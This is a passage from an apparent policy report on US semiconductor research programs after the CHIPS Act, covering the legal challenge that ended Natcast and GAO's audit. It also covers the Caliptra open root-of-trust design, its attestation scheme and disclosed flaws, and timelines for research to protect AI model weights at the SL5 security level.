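Congress passed the Government Corporation Control Act in 1945, when it was worried that agencies were using corporations to spend large sums without proper oversight. The act bars agencies from establishing or acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorizes them to. The Office of Legal Counsel told Commerce orally on August 20, 2025, that Natcast's creation had violated the act. Lutnick canceled the agreement five days later, and the office issued its written opinion on September 2.

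The opinion first considers whether Congress specifically authorized the corporation. Commerce had relied on two provisions of the CHIPS Act, one requiring a public-private consortium and another allowing contracts, grants and other transactions. Neither mentions a corporation. Elsewhere in the same legislation, Congress expressly directed the energy secretary to set up a nonprofit foundation and the defense secretary to study whether to create a semiconductor manufacturing corporation. The office inferred that Congress knew how to authorize a corporation and had chosen not to for the NSTC.

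The next question was whether Commerce had established Natcast, even though private citizens signed the papers. The office distinguished this from acquiring a corporation, which requires ownership or control. An agency can establish a corporation just by bringing it into existence, whether or not it controls it afterward. The opinion considers three factors:

- whether the founders had a direct or indirect association with the agency
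- how far the agency supported or encouraged the founding
- how much the agency contributed to the corporation's founding documents

In 2000 the office had approved a NASA partnership with a company that private investors had founded without the agency's help. Commerce, by contrast, had chosen the committee that selected Natcast's founders, one of whom had recently advised the commerce secretary. It had also advertised the need for an operator and paid for the guidebook from which the trustees copied much of their paperwork. The office found that all three factors indicated that Commerce had created Natcast.

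The office then used four more factors to decide whether Natcast acted as an agency: whether the government created it, what its purpose and functions were, who funded it, and how much the government controlled its operations. The government had created Natcast to do a job that Congress had given to Commerce, and Natcast started with no private funding.

The evidence on control was mixed. Commerce could reject certain projects and review Natcast's financial plans, but the office found no evidence that Commerce appointed Natcast's board or prevented it from making policy. The office decided that the other factors outweighed this one, and said weak government control could be a reason for closer scrutiny, because Congress had passed the act to stop corporations from spending federal money without supervision.

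Finally, the office addressed its earlier informal advice to the Biden administration, which was that the plan complied with the act but that the question was close and the legal risk significant. That advice relied on a 2006 opinion about a foundation that the United States and Canada planned to create under a trade settlement. The US trade representative would choose a group of private citizens, who would choose the foundation's board. The 2006 opinion suggested that this arrangement probably did not amount to establishing a corporation, partly because the directors could change the foundation's charter and bylaws.

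The 2025 opinion withdrew both the informal advice and the relevant passages from 2006. It reasoned that an agency cannot use private citizens to create a corporation that it could not create itself. It also noted that nearly every corporation can change its bylaws, so the act would have almost no effect if this freedom were decisive.

### How strong was the legal case?

Natcast appears to have shut down without suing, so no court has had to decide whether the opinion was right. The office interprets the law for the executive branch, but its opinions do not bind judges.

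Natcast's defenders can fairly complain about the change of position. Commerce had consulted the Justice Department, and the selection committee closely resembled the group in the 2006 opinion. An agency that loses a ten-year program because the legal advice it followed has changed will have trouble finding partners for the next one. But there were also good reasons to treat Natcast differently. The foundation in the 2006 case was to get its money from Canada, and the office had not given a definite answer because the foundation clearly would not act as an agency. The 2025 opinion also cites a 1998 letter in which GAO's lawyers said an agency could not avoid the act by directing another organization to incorporate the new body.

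The opinion seems strongest on specific authorization and on whether Commerce established Natcast. Its treatment of government control is awkward for future founders. According to a footnote, the arrangement might create a separate problem under the 1945 act if Commerce kept significant control over Natcast's operations, and might violate the constitutional limits on handing government power to private parties if it did not. Some of the people who ran Natcast told Zhang that Commerce had too little control over it, while others thought Commerce's veto was excessive.

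The weakest step in the legal reasoning was from the opinion to the cancellation. The office concluded that Natcast's creation was illegal, but said only that this could affect the validity of its contracts "under certain circumstances". Lutnick declared every agreement between Natcast and Commerce void from the beginning, which allowed him to ignore the limits on termination. A court might have agreed with him, but the opinion he relied on did not settle whether the agreements were void.

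### The center inside Commerce

The Department of Commerce announced in a press release that NIST would take over the center immediately. Natcast laid off its staff and shut down in September 2025, and Commerce canceled the award for the Albany laboratory along with the rest. One former Commerce official estimated that NIST would need 200 to 300 people to carry out Natcast's plans. Another said almost everyone at Commerce who had overseen the center had already left that year.

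Commerce's new plan required fewer people. In September 2025 the department published a broad agency announcement, an open invitation for research proposals, as its main way of spending the CHIPS research money. Until September 2029, companies can apply for awards of at least $10 million, starting with a white paper of up to five pages. Deputy Secretary Paul Dabbar wanted the process to move on a "business-like timeline". The announcement lists artificial intelligence, quantum technology and biotechnology as particular interests. GAO notes that it does not say Commerce is soliciting projects for the NSTC.

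The center got a new founding document in spring 2026, NIST's *Charter of the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2026), which puts NIST's CHIPS research office in charge. Members will include companies that win awards, several federal agencies, and any other organizations the office invites. The office must ask members about their research priorities and may consider their views when choosing investments. The charter has no steering committee, gives members no vote, and does not commit the Commerce Department to any spending. A Commerce official can change the charter at any time after notifying members.

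This arrangement gives Commerce clear responsibility for the center, as Lutnick wanted, but companies have little reason to base their plans on it. If a chip designer lent engineers to the center for two years, the center's purpose could change before they finished. A former Commerce official told Zhang that many companies had spent years working with Natcast and would probably not engage with its replacement.

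### Shares in exchange for research money

Under the new announcement, Commerce may ask award recipients for shares, rights to buy shares later, royalties or licenses to their inventions. GAO lists three final awards by mid-2026, all of which gave Commerce shares. SandboxAQ is getting $500 million to use AI to find new chipmaking materials, I-Pulse $250 million for chips that work in harsh environments, and xLight $150 million for a new light source for lithography. Commerce had also signed nine preliminary agreements for quantum computing, worth about $2 billion.

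The awards continued through the autumn. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips* reports four more preliminary agreements, two of them with fusion energy companies. Commerce would receive a non-voting stake in each company. On November 24, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) announced a final award of up to $38 million to Diraq, a quantum-computing company.

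The main argument for taking shares is that taxpayers who pay for risky research should benefit if it succeeds. Commerce's most profitable stake so far came from the separate factory program. In August 2025 Commerce received 9.9 percent of Intel, then worth $8.9 billion, and by July 15, 2026, the shares were worth about $44.6 billion. But in exchange for the stake, Commerce dropped the construction milestones Intel had not yet reached, which gave up a way of making sure that Intel built what it had promised. Commerce now counts all six of Intel's subsidized projects as complete because the company has spent enough money on them.

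Natcast had also planned to take shares, but for a different purpose. According to Goetzel, its fund would have held small stakes in start-ups, avoided board seats and tried to attract private investors to neglected technologies. House Science Committee Democrats (2025) accept that the venture-capital model is sometimes appropriate, but argue that established companies, which lead most semiconductor research, will not want to give up shares or inventions in exchange for federal money. They also argue that Congress intended the program to support the whole industry.

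For AI security, the equity model could suit small suppliers of shielded racks and similar equipment, who may be willing to give up a minority stake for capital. It is a poor way to fund a shared laboratory that attacks accelerators, because the laboratory would have no profits for Commerce to share. The model would also have little influence on Nvidia, which does not need the money.

### SMART USA and the packaging awards

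Commerce also ended a similar program run by an existing organization, which suggests that Natcast's legal status was not the only problem. In January 2025, Commerce had awarded $285 million to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an established nonprofit consortium, to operate an institute called SMART USA. The institute worked on digital twins, which are computer models that use live factory data to predict problems and test improvements. It had more than 100 member companies and universities and planned seven regional hubs.

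House Science Committee Democrats describe an orderly selection process. Commerce opened the competition in May 2024, held two main rounds, began negotiations in November and made the award in January 2025. Commerce ended the award in December 2025 under a termination-for-convenience clause. Officials told GAO that the institute did not fit the administration's priorities. The institute closed in February 2026, and the corporation laid off more than two-thirds of its employees.

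SMART USA, which Commerce had not created and had chosen through open competition, lasted only a few months longer than Natcast. Natcast's agreement had protected it against termination for convenience but had a possible legal flaw. Commerce identified no such flaw in SMART USA's award, but the award was easy to cancel.

Commerce also terminated one of three $100 million packaging awards in April 2026, before paying anything. A second recipient received about $11.3 million, but Commerce stopped paying for milestones completed after April 2025, and the recipient eventually stopped work. The third recipient had received no money by July 2026, when officials were still deciding whether to change or cancel the two remaining awards.

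### What the auditors found

GAO reported in August 2026 that Commerce had canceled awards worth about $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided. Natcast's award accounted for $7.4 billion of this, and SMART USA and the terminated packaging award made up the rest. Most of the canceled money was still available for other projects, because Commerce had not yet paid it out.

Four years after the CHIPS Act, Commerce had spent only $506.8 million of the research money, or about 5 percent. This included $64.1 million in unrecoverable closeout costs for Natcast, such as leases. GAO estimates that the NSTC lost at least two years of planning because of the change of approach.

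The law's requirements for the center remained largely unmet, as GAO's comparison shows:

| Legal requirement | Status in GAO's 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Establish the center with the Defense Department | The charter names the department as a member, but Commerce had not engaged with its officials by May |
| Include companies, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | The charter names all three, but Commerce had not engaged with the two agencies by May |
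| Follow the national microelectronics research strategy | The charter does not mention the strategy |
| Emphasize four technical areas, including security measurement | The funding announcement makes projects in these areas eligible |
| Create an investment fund with the private sector | Commerce changed the announcement to allow investments, but did not involve the private sector |
| Work with other agencies and universities on training | Commerce had no detailed plan and had not started working with them |

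The law also requires a separate advisory committee, which lapsed in November 2025. Commerce promised to establish a new one. It also agreed to GAO's recommendation that it produce detailed plans and timelines, which GAO wants by August 2027.

GAO compared Commerce's actions with the law and did not judge whether the new awards would produce better technology than Natcast would have. If xLight's light source works, it could be worth more to American chipmakers than a shared laboratory. The two lost years resulted mostly from replacing one institutional design with another, so they don't show that government-run centers are slow. Natcast did not last long enough to produce much research, and Commerce's version had hardly begun to operate as a consortium.

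NIST's own research changed less than any other part of the program, and it survived the change of president better than either outside operator did. Its scientists started 65 projects on measurement and standards from September 2023 onward. By May 2026, one was complete and 64 were still under way. The projects had cost $347.3 million, about two-thirds of everything Commerce had spent, and had led to dozens of publications and 25 new or proposed standards. But they are mainly for government scientists and do not give companies a shared laboratory or a say in what to study.

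### Hardware security in the program

Security has been part of the NSTC's legal mission from the beginning. One of the four areas its research must emphasize is "metrology for security and supply chain verification". Metrology is the science of measurement and here includes ways to check that a chip is genuine and unaltered. The investment fund must also support this subject. Both Natcast's consortium agreement and the new charter repeat these requirements.

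The clearest example among the new awards is a proposed award to OBSIDIA Semiconductors for systems that detect counterfeit and malicious components without damaging them. The company would receive up to $34 million, about 4 percent of the $874 million in seven preliminary agreements that the Department of Commerce announced in July 2026. Commerce specifically mentioned AI supply chains in the announcement, but it still had to review the project before making a final award. In an internal project, NIST is also developing three-dimensional images of features below a chip's surface, which could help inspectors find hidden changes.

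The factory program has much more money for security. Congress reserved $3.5 billion of its $39 billion for Secure Enclave, which is meant to give the Defense Department and intelligence agencies a safe supply of advanced chips. Secure Enclave funds production for government customers, so AI companies would benefit only if they could use the same factories or methods.

If OBSIDIA's technology works, an AI data center could use it to inspect accelerators on arrival for sabotage in the supply chain, which is one SL5 problem. It would not stop someone from later opening a genuine accelerator and reading the weights from its memory. None of Natcast's three facilities was mainly for security, but the Arizona plant could have helped with this harder problem. Researchers there could have made small batches of chips with different tamper sensors, tried to break into them, and revised the designs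 before asking Nvidia or Google to commit to one. Commerce could still pay a company to do this work under its announcement, but the company would probably own the results, and its competitors might have to repeat the experiments.

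## Industry-led open hardware: Caliptra

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that every other security check on the device relies on. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in October 2022 for data center chips, including processors, AI accelerators and storage controllers. Any chipmaker can use it in products for free. The companies do the engineering, and the government sets standards and buys chips like any other customer.

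Caliptra's main advantage over the other arrangements is that its founders include some of the world's largest chip buyers. A cloud company can refuse to buy chips that lack a particular security feature, and few suppliers can afford to lose that business. The 450-millimeter wafer program developed tools for an industry that never adopted the wafers, and an FFRDC can publish an excellent design that chipmakers ignore. Work is less likely to go unused in this way when the customers help write the specification.

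According to *Caliptra*, an article by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, the project began because Microsoft and Google each wanted a different root of trust in their own chips and their suppliers' chips. AMD, which sells to both, tried to get them to agree on one. After talking to engineers on the project, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in every computing, networking and storage-controller chip they buy for their data centers. But Shah (2022) reported in *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra* that the two companies' executives would not say whether or when their cloud services would use it.

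Caliptra is a good example of pre-competitive research. The companies give up little by sharing the design. An engineer told SemiAnalysis that it takes up well under one square millimeter on a 7-nanometer-class chip, whereas a large AI accelerator covers hundreds. The founders also don't expect Caliptra to win them customers. An AMD security director said it was "not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'".

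The government has influenced Caliptra's design without paying for it or voting on it. Caliptra follows NIST's guidelines for protecting firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. Its designers assume that any encryption method NIST has not approved provides no security, and newer versions use the algorithms that the NSA requires for national security systems. The government could do more as a customer, for instance by requiring Caliptra in the supercomputers it orders for Los Alamos.

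### From a secret to an identity

Operators cannot rely on an accelerator's firmware to verify itself, because malicious firmware would report that it is genuine. Caliptra therefore adds a small separate processor inside the chip, with its own memory and encryption circuits. This processor is among the first parts of the chip to start, and it records the firmware that loads afterward.

Version 2.1 of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification builds on an industry standard called DICE. As described in the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), DICE combines a secret unique to the device with a hash of the first code the device loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The resulting identity depends on both the device and its software.

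The process starts at the factory, where the manufacturer burns a secret random number into the chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite. The fuses hold the number in scrambled form, and only Caliptra's circuits have the key to unscramble it. Whenever the chip powers on, the circuits unscramble the number, derive the next value from it and immediately erase the unscrambled copy, without ever letting software read it.

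Caliptra then derives a pair of keys. The chip signs messages with the private key, which stays inside it, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. During production, the manufacturer gives the chip its factory identity by signing a certificate that the public key belongs to a genuine device.

A buyer can add a second identity by burning another random value into the fuses after delivery. A thief who copied the factory secret while the chip was on its way to the data center could still impersonate the factory identity, but could not calculate the new one. The buyer has to register the new identity carefully, because a thief who intercepted the registration might substitute a forgery. The chip has room for only two of these values, so a second-hand buyer may not be able to add one.

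Caliptra calculates a new secret for each later stage of startup. In simplified form, the first two are:

- secret for the first firmware = HMAC(previous secret, hash of the first firmware + security state)
- secret for the main firmware = mix(secret for the first firmware, hash of the main firmware)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a secret with other data and cannot practically be reversed. The security state records settings such as whether engineers have enabled debugging, which can expose a customer's unencrypted data. Each secret produces a new key pair, and each stage signs the next stage's certificate, which includes that next stage's hash. The first firmware also hides its own secret from the main firmware, so an attacker who takes over the main firmware cannot sign a false certificate for it.

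### Measurement and attestation

These identities cover Caliptra's own firmware, but an accelerator has much more firmware, including the code that controls its memory. In the original design, each piece of firmware hashes the next piece and stores the hash, called a measurement, in Caliptra before running that piece.

Caliptra adds each measurement to a register that nobody can simply overwrite. wolfSSL's *Caliptra*, an explanation by a company that makes encryption software, describes the only permitted operation:

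new value = hash(current value + new measurement)

An attacker who loads malicious firmware cannot delete its measurement without switching the chip off. Caliptra can hold only eight measurements before its main firmware starts. If the chip exceeds that number, it must disable attestation until it restarts, because a report with missing measurements would be misleading.

A weakness of the original design is that Caliptra relies on the rest of the chip to submit accurate measurements. The specification lists false measurements as a threat but gives no countermeasure. Version 2.0 added a second mode, subsystem mode, in which Caliptra receives the firmware itself and checks it before the chip runs it. Caliptra's own firmware needs signatures from both the manufacturer and the chip's owner.

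The last step is attestation, in which the device sends signed evidence about its identity and the software it has loaded. A server elsewhere in the data center sends the accelerator a random number. Caliptra signs this number together with the measurements, so an attacker cannot reuse an old report. The server follows the certificates back to an identity it trusts, then compares the measurements with a list of approved firmware.

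### An example of altered firmware

Suppose a data center installs 10,000 accelerators and registers an identity for each one. The approved memory-control firmware has the hash 7c41 (shortened to four characters). A foreign intelligence service then recruits a maintenance worker, who installs a modified version on one accelerator that lets the host processor read the accelerator's memory, where the model weights will be.

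In subsystem mode, Caliptra refuses to load the modified firmware if it has no valid signature. If the intelligence service has also stolen the signing keys, the firmware loads, but its hash is e09b. Caliptra's register then contains hash(0 + e09b) instead of the expected hash(0 + 7c41), and the firmware cannot set the register to the expected value.

Before the data center sends any weights, its server requests an attestation from the accelerator. The valid signature confirms the accelerator's identity, but the measurement is not on the approved list. The server therefore withholds the key that decrypts the weights and alerts the security team. The altered accelerator receives only an encrypted file.

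The worker could still succeed by getting e09b onto the approved list, perhaps with help from the person who maintains it. An attacker could also leave the stored firmware unchanged and exploit a bug in it once it is running. The measurement would still be 7c41, because Caliptra recorded it before the attack.

### Versions and post-quantum cryptography

The founders' first release, version 0.5, was a set of specifications that engineers could test on reprogrammable chips. Russinovich, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, wrote at the time that the circuit design and firmware would follow. The dates in this table from version 1.0 onward come from the project roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slide presentation, *Caliptra*.

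| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | October 2022 | First public specifications |
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Identity, measurement and attestation |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Bug fixes and faster signature checks |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | Subsystem mode and post-quantum signatures |
| 2.1 | September 2025 | Post-quantum key exchange and keys for encrypted storage |

Shah pointed out that version 0.5 did not protect against quantum computers, which may eventually break the encryption most computers now use. Version 1.0 added limited support for LMS, a signature method that should resist quantum attacks. Version 2.0 added ML-DSA, a more general method that NIST has standardized. Each certificate now has one conventional signature and one ML-DSA signature.

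Version 2.1 added ML-KEM, which lets two devices agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper has a quantum computer. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the circuit design on October 15 and said it would help against attackers who record encrypted data now to decrypt it later. This protection matters for any model weights that will still be valuable in ten years.

The storage feature in version 2.1, called L.O.C.K., manages the keys for drives that encrypt their own contents. Microsoft developed it with Google and three storage hardware makers, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. Someone who stole a drive of training checkpoints could not read them without the separately protected key. L.O.C.K. also shows that companies outside the founding group can help add a substantial feature.

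Caliptra 2.2 was on the program for the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists talks on loading firmware over USB and on more thorough testing of the design. Engineers from Marvell and Altera planned to present a way for Caliptra to supply encryption keys to other parts of a chip, including its memory and external connections. This could be especially useful in AI clusters, where chips exchange weights and training data over fast links.

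### Which chips contain it

By late 2026, the clearest public examples of chips with Caliptra were those that manage servers. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its control chips. ASPEED is a leading maker of server-management chips, and the *AST2700 Enablement Guide*, a developer's tutorial, describes the company's AST2700 as having Caliptra built in. A tutorial is weak evidence on its own, but Antmicro's *Caliptra*, a website about the project, also lists ASPEED as a contributor.

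Server-management chips are worth protecting because they can control and debug the main processors, sometimes bypassing other defenses. But they don't hold model weights, and an accelerator without a root of trust would still be vulnerable even if the server's management chip had one.

The founders' own use of Caliptra is harder to establish. SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft were aiming to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following soon after. In a conference presentation, Microsoft (2025) listed Caliptra as part of Azure's security architecture, which suggests a serious commitment, but it did not identify a product. The CHIPS Alliance's announcement of version 2.1 and its program for the 2026 summit don't name any AI accelerator that contains Caliptra. Some may contain it, since chipmakers don't advertise every security component. A buyer could check by reading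 a chip's factory certificate, which has to include the name Caliptra.

Amazon could be an important gap in Caliptra's adoption. Shah noted in 2022 that Amazon and Apple relied on hardware they designed themselves and did not belong to the Open Compute Project. A requirement from Google and Microsoft would not directly affect accelerators that Amazon designs for its own data centers.

### Security reviews and flaws

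Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Caliptra version 0.9 in August and September 2023 (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2023). According to the full report (NCC Group, 2023), the reviewers were to check several things that matter for attestation, including whether the firmware erased secrets after using them and how well it resisted fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's power or timing to make it skip a security check. They examined a much smaller design than the current one, so their work provides little evidence about subsystem mode.

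According to the project's slides, outside auditors have reviewed the circuit design, the permanent startup code and the firmware under an Open Compute Project program called S.A.F.E. The project also describes Caliptra as "ready" for federal certification of its encryption, meaning that the design should be able to pass but each finished product still needs certification. At the 2026 summit, Samsung engineers planned to explain what L.O.C.K. still needed to meet the federal requirements.

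In August 2026 the project disclosed a flaw that these reviews had missed and that could have defeated the check in the example above. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that an attacker could change new firmware after Caliptra had verified it in one area of memory but before the chip loaded it. Attestation would still report the original firmware's hash, so the operator would see the approved 7c41 while the chip ran the altered firmware.

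To exploit the flaw, an attacker must first control the firmware on another processor in the chip and have access to unprotected memory. The project rated the flaw as medium severity partly for this reason. That rating is reassuring for an ordinary company, but less so for SL5, where a state could use another flaw to gain that control and then use this one to hide it.

The flaw is in Caliptra's startup code, which a manufacturer cannot replace after making the chip. The affected releases listed in OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) date from February and March 2026, so few chips with this code had probably reached customers by August. If researchers had found the flaw two years later, it could have been in millions of devices.

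The project also reported at least three other flaws in 2026:

- A privileged attacker could make Caliptra stop working by sending it unchecked memory addresses. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) notes that any wider effect depends on how the chipmaker integrated Caliptra.
- A token that unlocked debugging on one device could also work on others under the same unlocking authority, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-11836*.
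- An encryption function could omit the first batch of data from its tamper check, so an attacker could change that data without detection. OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* says this happened only with particular settings.

All three affected version 2.1, and the last two also affected version 2.0. Four flaws in a year are not alarming for a design this complicated, and finding them early is much better than finding them in finished chips. But they suggest that Caliptra's larger scope has made flaws more likely. A Microsoft engineer told SemiAnalysis in 2022 that security technologies often get weaker as companies add functions, and that he wanted to keep Caliptra "very clean and lean". Version 2.1 does much more than the design he was describing. Google, Microsoft and the nonprofit lowRISC have since expanded the testing for version 2.2.

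### Who decides what goes in

Two industry organizations host the project. The Open Compute Project, whose members design data center hardware together, publishes the main specifications. The CHIPS Alliance hosts the circuit design and firmware, which it agreed to do two months after the project was first announced (CHIPS Alliance, 2022).

The CHIPS Alliance is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Its first supporters were Google, Western Digital and two smaller chip companies, Esperanto Technologies and SiFive. It is unrelated to the CHIPS Act, which Congress passed more than three years after the Linux Foundation (2019) announced the alliance.

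Anyone can attend Caliptra's meetings or contribute to the project after signing a free license agreement. *Caliptra Contributing Process* (Whitehead and Trippel) allows outsiders to submit small corrections directly but requires a written proposal for a large change, such as a new hardware component or anything that affects security. The proposal must cover the change's purpose, testing and future maintenance. The project's technical committee reviews proposals every two weeks. Engineers from the founding companies then check the finished work, partly with commercial design tools that a volunteer may not have.

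A national laboratory could use the same process. For example, Sandia could propose a better defense against fault injection if it could explain the defense in public.

The technical committee consists of AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and it decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. It also controls the project's governance and licenses the Caliptra trademark. If each company has one vote, the arithmetic is simple:

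- three-quarters of four is three, so three companies can approve a change
- two companies can block a change, because only two votes remain
- one company cannot block a change that the other three support

AMD and Nvidia mainly sell chips, while Google and Microsoft buy them in large numbers and also design their own. Neither pair can pass a feature without at least one vote from the other. This requirement should keep out features that are impractical to build, but it may also keep out expensive protections that only one or two of the companies need.

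The committee's membership does not seem to have changed, since the October 2025 announcement of version 2.1 names the same four partners. Intel, Marvell, Samsung and NXP all had speakers in Caliptra-related sessions at the 2026 summit, but taking part does not give a company a vote. The leading AI developers that don't sell chips or cloud services, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have no seat either. They can submit proposals, or ask their cloud providers to vote for what they need.

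The alliance's own board has broader membership. CHIPS Alliance's *Governance* lists representatives from Qualcomm, several smaller companies, a US university and ISCAS, the software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. ISCAS does not control Caliptra, because the board sets general policy and leaves projects much freedom, but classified research would still need a different host organization.

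OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, gives more responsibility to a neutral organization, the nonprofit lowRISC. It began as a design for a separate security chip, whereas Caliptra is a block inside a larger chip. OpenTitan's published membership list shows two people each from lowRISC and the chipmaker Nuvoton on its technical committee, one from Google, and an empty seat for the security company Giesecke & Devrient. A lowRISC employee chairs the committee by default but has no extra vote. OpenTitan's *Technical Charter* also lets anyone contribute. A nonprofit with its own engineers can maintain parts of a design that no single company wants to maintain, although it still needs companies to fund the work. The two projects share some expertise. The lowRISC engineer who chairs OpenTitan's committee was due to present the new Caliptra tests in October 2026, and Google's representative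 on the committee co-wrote Caliptra's contribution process.

### The limits against a capable state

Caliptra's designers did not set out to meet SL5, but for the most valuable secrets they assume that an attacker already controls all the chip's replaceable firmware, including Caliptra's own. Caliptra's specification excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package, though a hostile state with access to a stolen accelerator would have the microscopes and ion beams to do so. The specification covers attacks from outside the package, such as measuring radio emissions or disturbing the power supply, but strongly recommends countermeasures rather than requiring them.

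Caliptra's designers also leave much of the factory's security to the manufacturer. A factory insider could copy device secrets or program the same secret into several chips. The owner's additional identity helps if the insider copied the secret before delivery, but not if the manufacturer knowingly signs malicious firmware. Caliptra cannot stop a trusted data center employee from approving the wrong firmware or misusing legitimate access to the weights.

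The accelerator's arithmetic circuits and main memory are outside Caliptra. An attacker might learn about the weights from the power those circuits use, even if Caliptra protects its own keys perfectly. Attestation also would not have detected LeftoverLocals, a flaw that exposed data in graphics chips, because an affected chip could have been running genuine firmware. It would likewise miss an attacker who extracts secrets by combining individually approved operations.

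Chipmakers can also make mistakes when they add Caliptra to a product. The August 2026 flaw was dangerous only if another processor could write to an unprotected area of memory, and that depends partly on the surrounding chip. Two accelerators with identical copies of Caliptra may therefore differ greatly in security. The project asks chipmakers to use its code without modification, and the committee can set conditions for using the Caliptra name, but the finished chip still needs testing. The government could pay a national laboratory to do that testing, or require it for the chips it buys.

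Industry-led development works worst for research that has no early buyer. Caliptra's founders mostly standardized techniques they already understood. Microsoft had released an earlier open security design, Cerberus, in 2017, and SemiAnalysis compares Caliptra to Google's Titan. Microsoft and Google both wanted a root of trust before the project began, and disagreed mainly about the details. No comparable group of customers is asking for an accelerator that can withstand a state laboratory's attempt to open it. If a government program developed a suitable tamper sensor, Caliptra could be a good way to get it into many companies' chips, but three of the four founders would first have to agree that it was worth the space on the chip.

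## How fast each arrangement can start and whether it lasts

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A research body that opened in early 2027 would have one to three years to help. People who want government and industry to do this research together disagree about whether to spend any of that time setting up a new institution.

Some proposals would rely on existing organizations. Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assigns the work to current agencies and allows two to three years for it. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but would start by getting classified computing through NIST's existing ties with the Energy Department's laboratories.

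Others worry that an existing organization hosting joint research will put its own work first. IFP's *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024) warns that a research center built beside a company's factory might have to adopt the company's priorities or reserve machine time for the company's private projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* raises a similar concern about existing FFRDCs, which serve other missions, and recommends that Commerce sponsor a new one within two years.

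The federation's argument is weaker for SL5 than for its own subject, which is mainly testing AI models and supporting standards and export controls. The federation describes NIST's cybersecurity center as focused on security, which is roughly what SL5 research needs. IFP's warning is harder to dismiss. As a compromise, the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) suggests using an existing building to save time, but not one on the site of a single participating company or agency. Taken literally, this would rule out Sandia if the Energy Department were a member.

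### Five starting times

This table gives the main dates for one example of each arrangement. The last column counts from the start to the first usable result.

| Arrangement | Start | First money | First staff | First usable result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | August 1987, companies form it | 1987, federal start-up grant | 1988, Noyce and engineers on loan | End of 1992 (target), advanced chips made with US equipment | 64 |
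| NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC | April 2013, first public notice | September 2014, $29 million | After September 2014, about 40 planned | July 2015, first draft guide | 27 |
| Laboratory CRADA on extreme-ultraviolet lithography | September 1997, signing | 1997, from the companies | Existing laboratory staff | April 2001, working prototype | 43 |
| NSTC under Natcast | August 2022, CHIPS Act becomes law | November 2023, first agreement | From late 2023 | July 2025, Albany laboratory opens | 35 |
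| Caliptra | October 2022, first public specifications | Founders' own budgets | Founders' own engineers | February 2024, version 1.0 | 16 |

SEMATECH started before the government had finished organizing its side. Tech Monitor reported that the National Science Foundation was giving the proposed consortium $3 million for start-up work while Congress was still considering $100 million a year. According to a 1992 GAO report, Congress authorized the larger grants in December 1987, and DARPA took over supervision the following April. GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* noted that the consortium's federal advisory council still had no members in November 1989. By then, SEMATECH had changed its main strategy.

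The NSTC took longer because Commerce had to create an operator first:

- President Biden signed the CHIPS Act on August 9, 2022, and the trustees incorporated Natcast on October 19, 2023, about 14 months later.
- Commerce signed the long-term agreement on January 16, 2025, about 29 months after the act.
- Lutnick declared the agreement void on August 25, 2025, about seven months after that.

Commerce therefore spent roughly four times as long arranging the ten-year agreement as it spent honoring it. Counting from January 2021, when Congress first ordered the center but provided no money for it, adds another 19 months to the setup time.

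NIST's FFRDC took 17 months from first notice to contract. By December 2013, NIST had published all three required notices. That month it released a partial draft of the contract terms and invited bidders to an industry day in January. The final request for proposals came out in April 2014, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, so preparation took about 12 months and the competition five. A sponsor that finished its paperwork during the compulsory 90-day notice period and then ran an equally quick competition could plausibly sign a contract in about eight months. Recent centers have taken longer, and the Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time at about 18 months.

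The table is better evidence about how long each arrangement takes to organize than about how quickly it does research, because the examples are not strictly comparable. SEMATECH's founders and Caliptra's had been talking before the dates in the table, whereas progress for the FFRDC and the NSTC is timed from a public act. The results differ even more. A draft guide takes much less work than a lithography machine, and the Albany laboratory was a place to do research rather than a result of it. Caliptra's founders mostly standardized methods they already understood. NIST's cybersecurity center had been running since February 2012, so its first guide drew on work that began before MITRE's contract. SEMATECH also produced smaller useful results well before 1992.

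Even so, a new body would have little time to meet the Task Force's target. If a sponsor announced a new FFRDC in January 2027 and matched NIST's pace, it would sign a contract in June 2028 and publish a first draft guide in about April 2029. At the NSTC's pace, a new center would get its long-term agreement in June 2029. The National Academies estimate that a public-private partnership needs six to 12 months to find members and money, and that technical advances generally take three to five years. On that timeline, a new consortium would produce its main results in 2030 or later. Chip designers would need those results even earlier, before tapeout.

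Research meant to influence the first SL5 systems will therefore have to start in existing organizations. A new body could still be worth founding for later generations of chips and for keeping SL5 defenses current.

### Signing agreements with the laboratories

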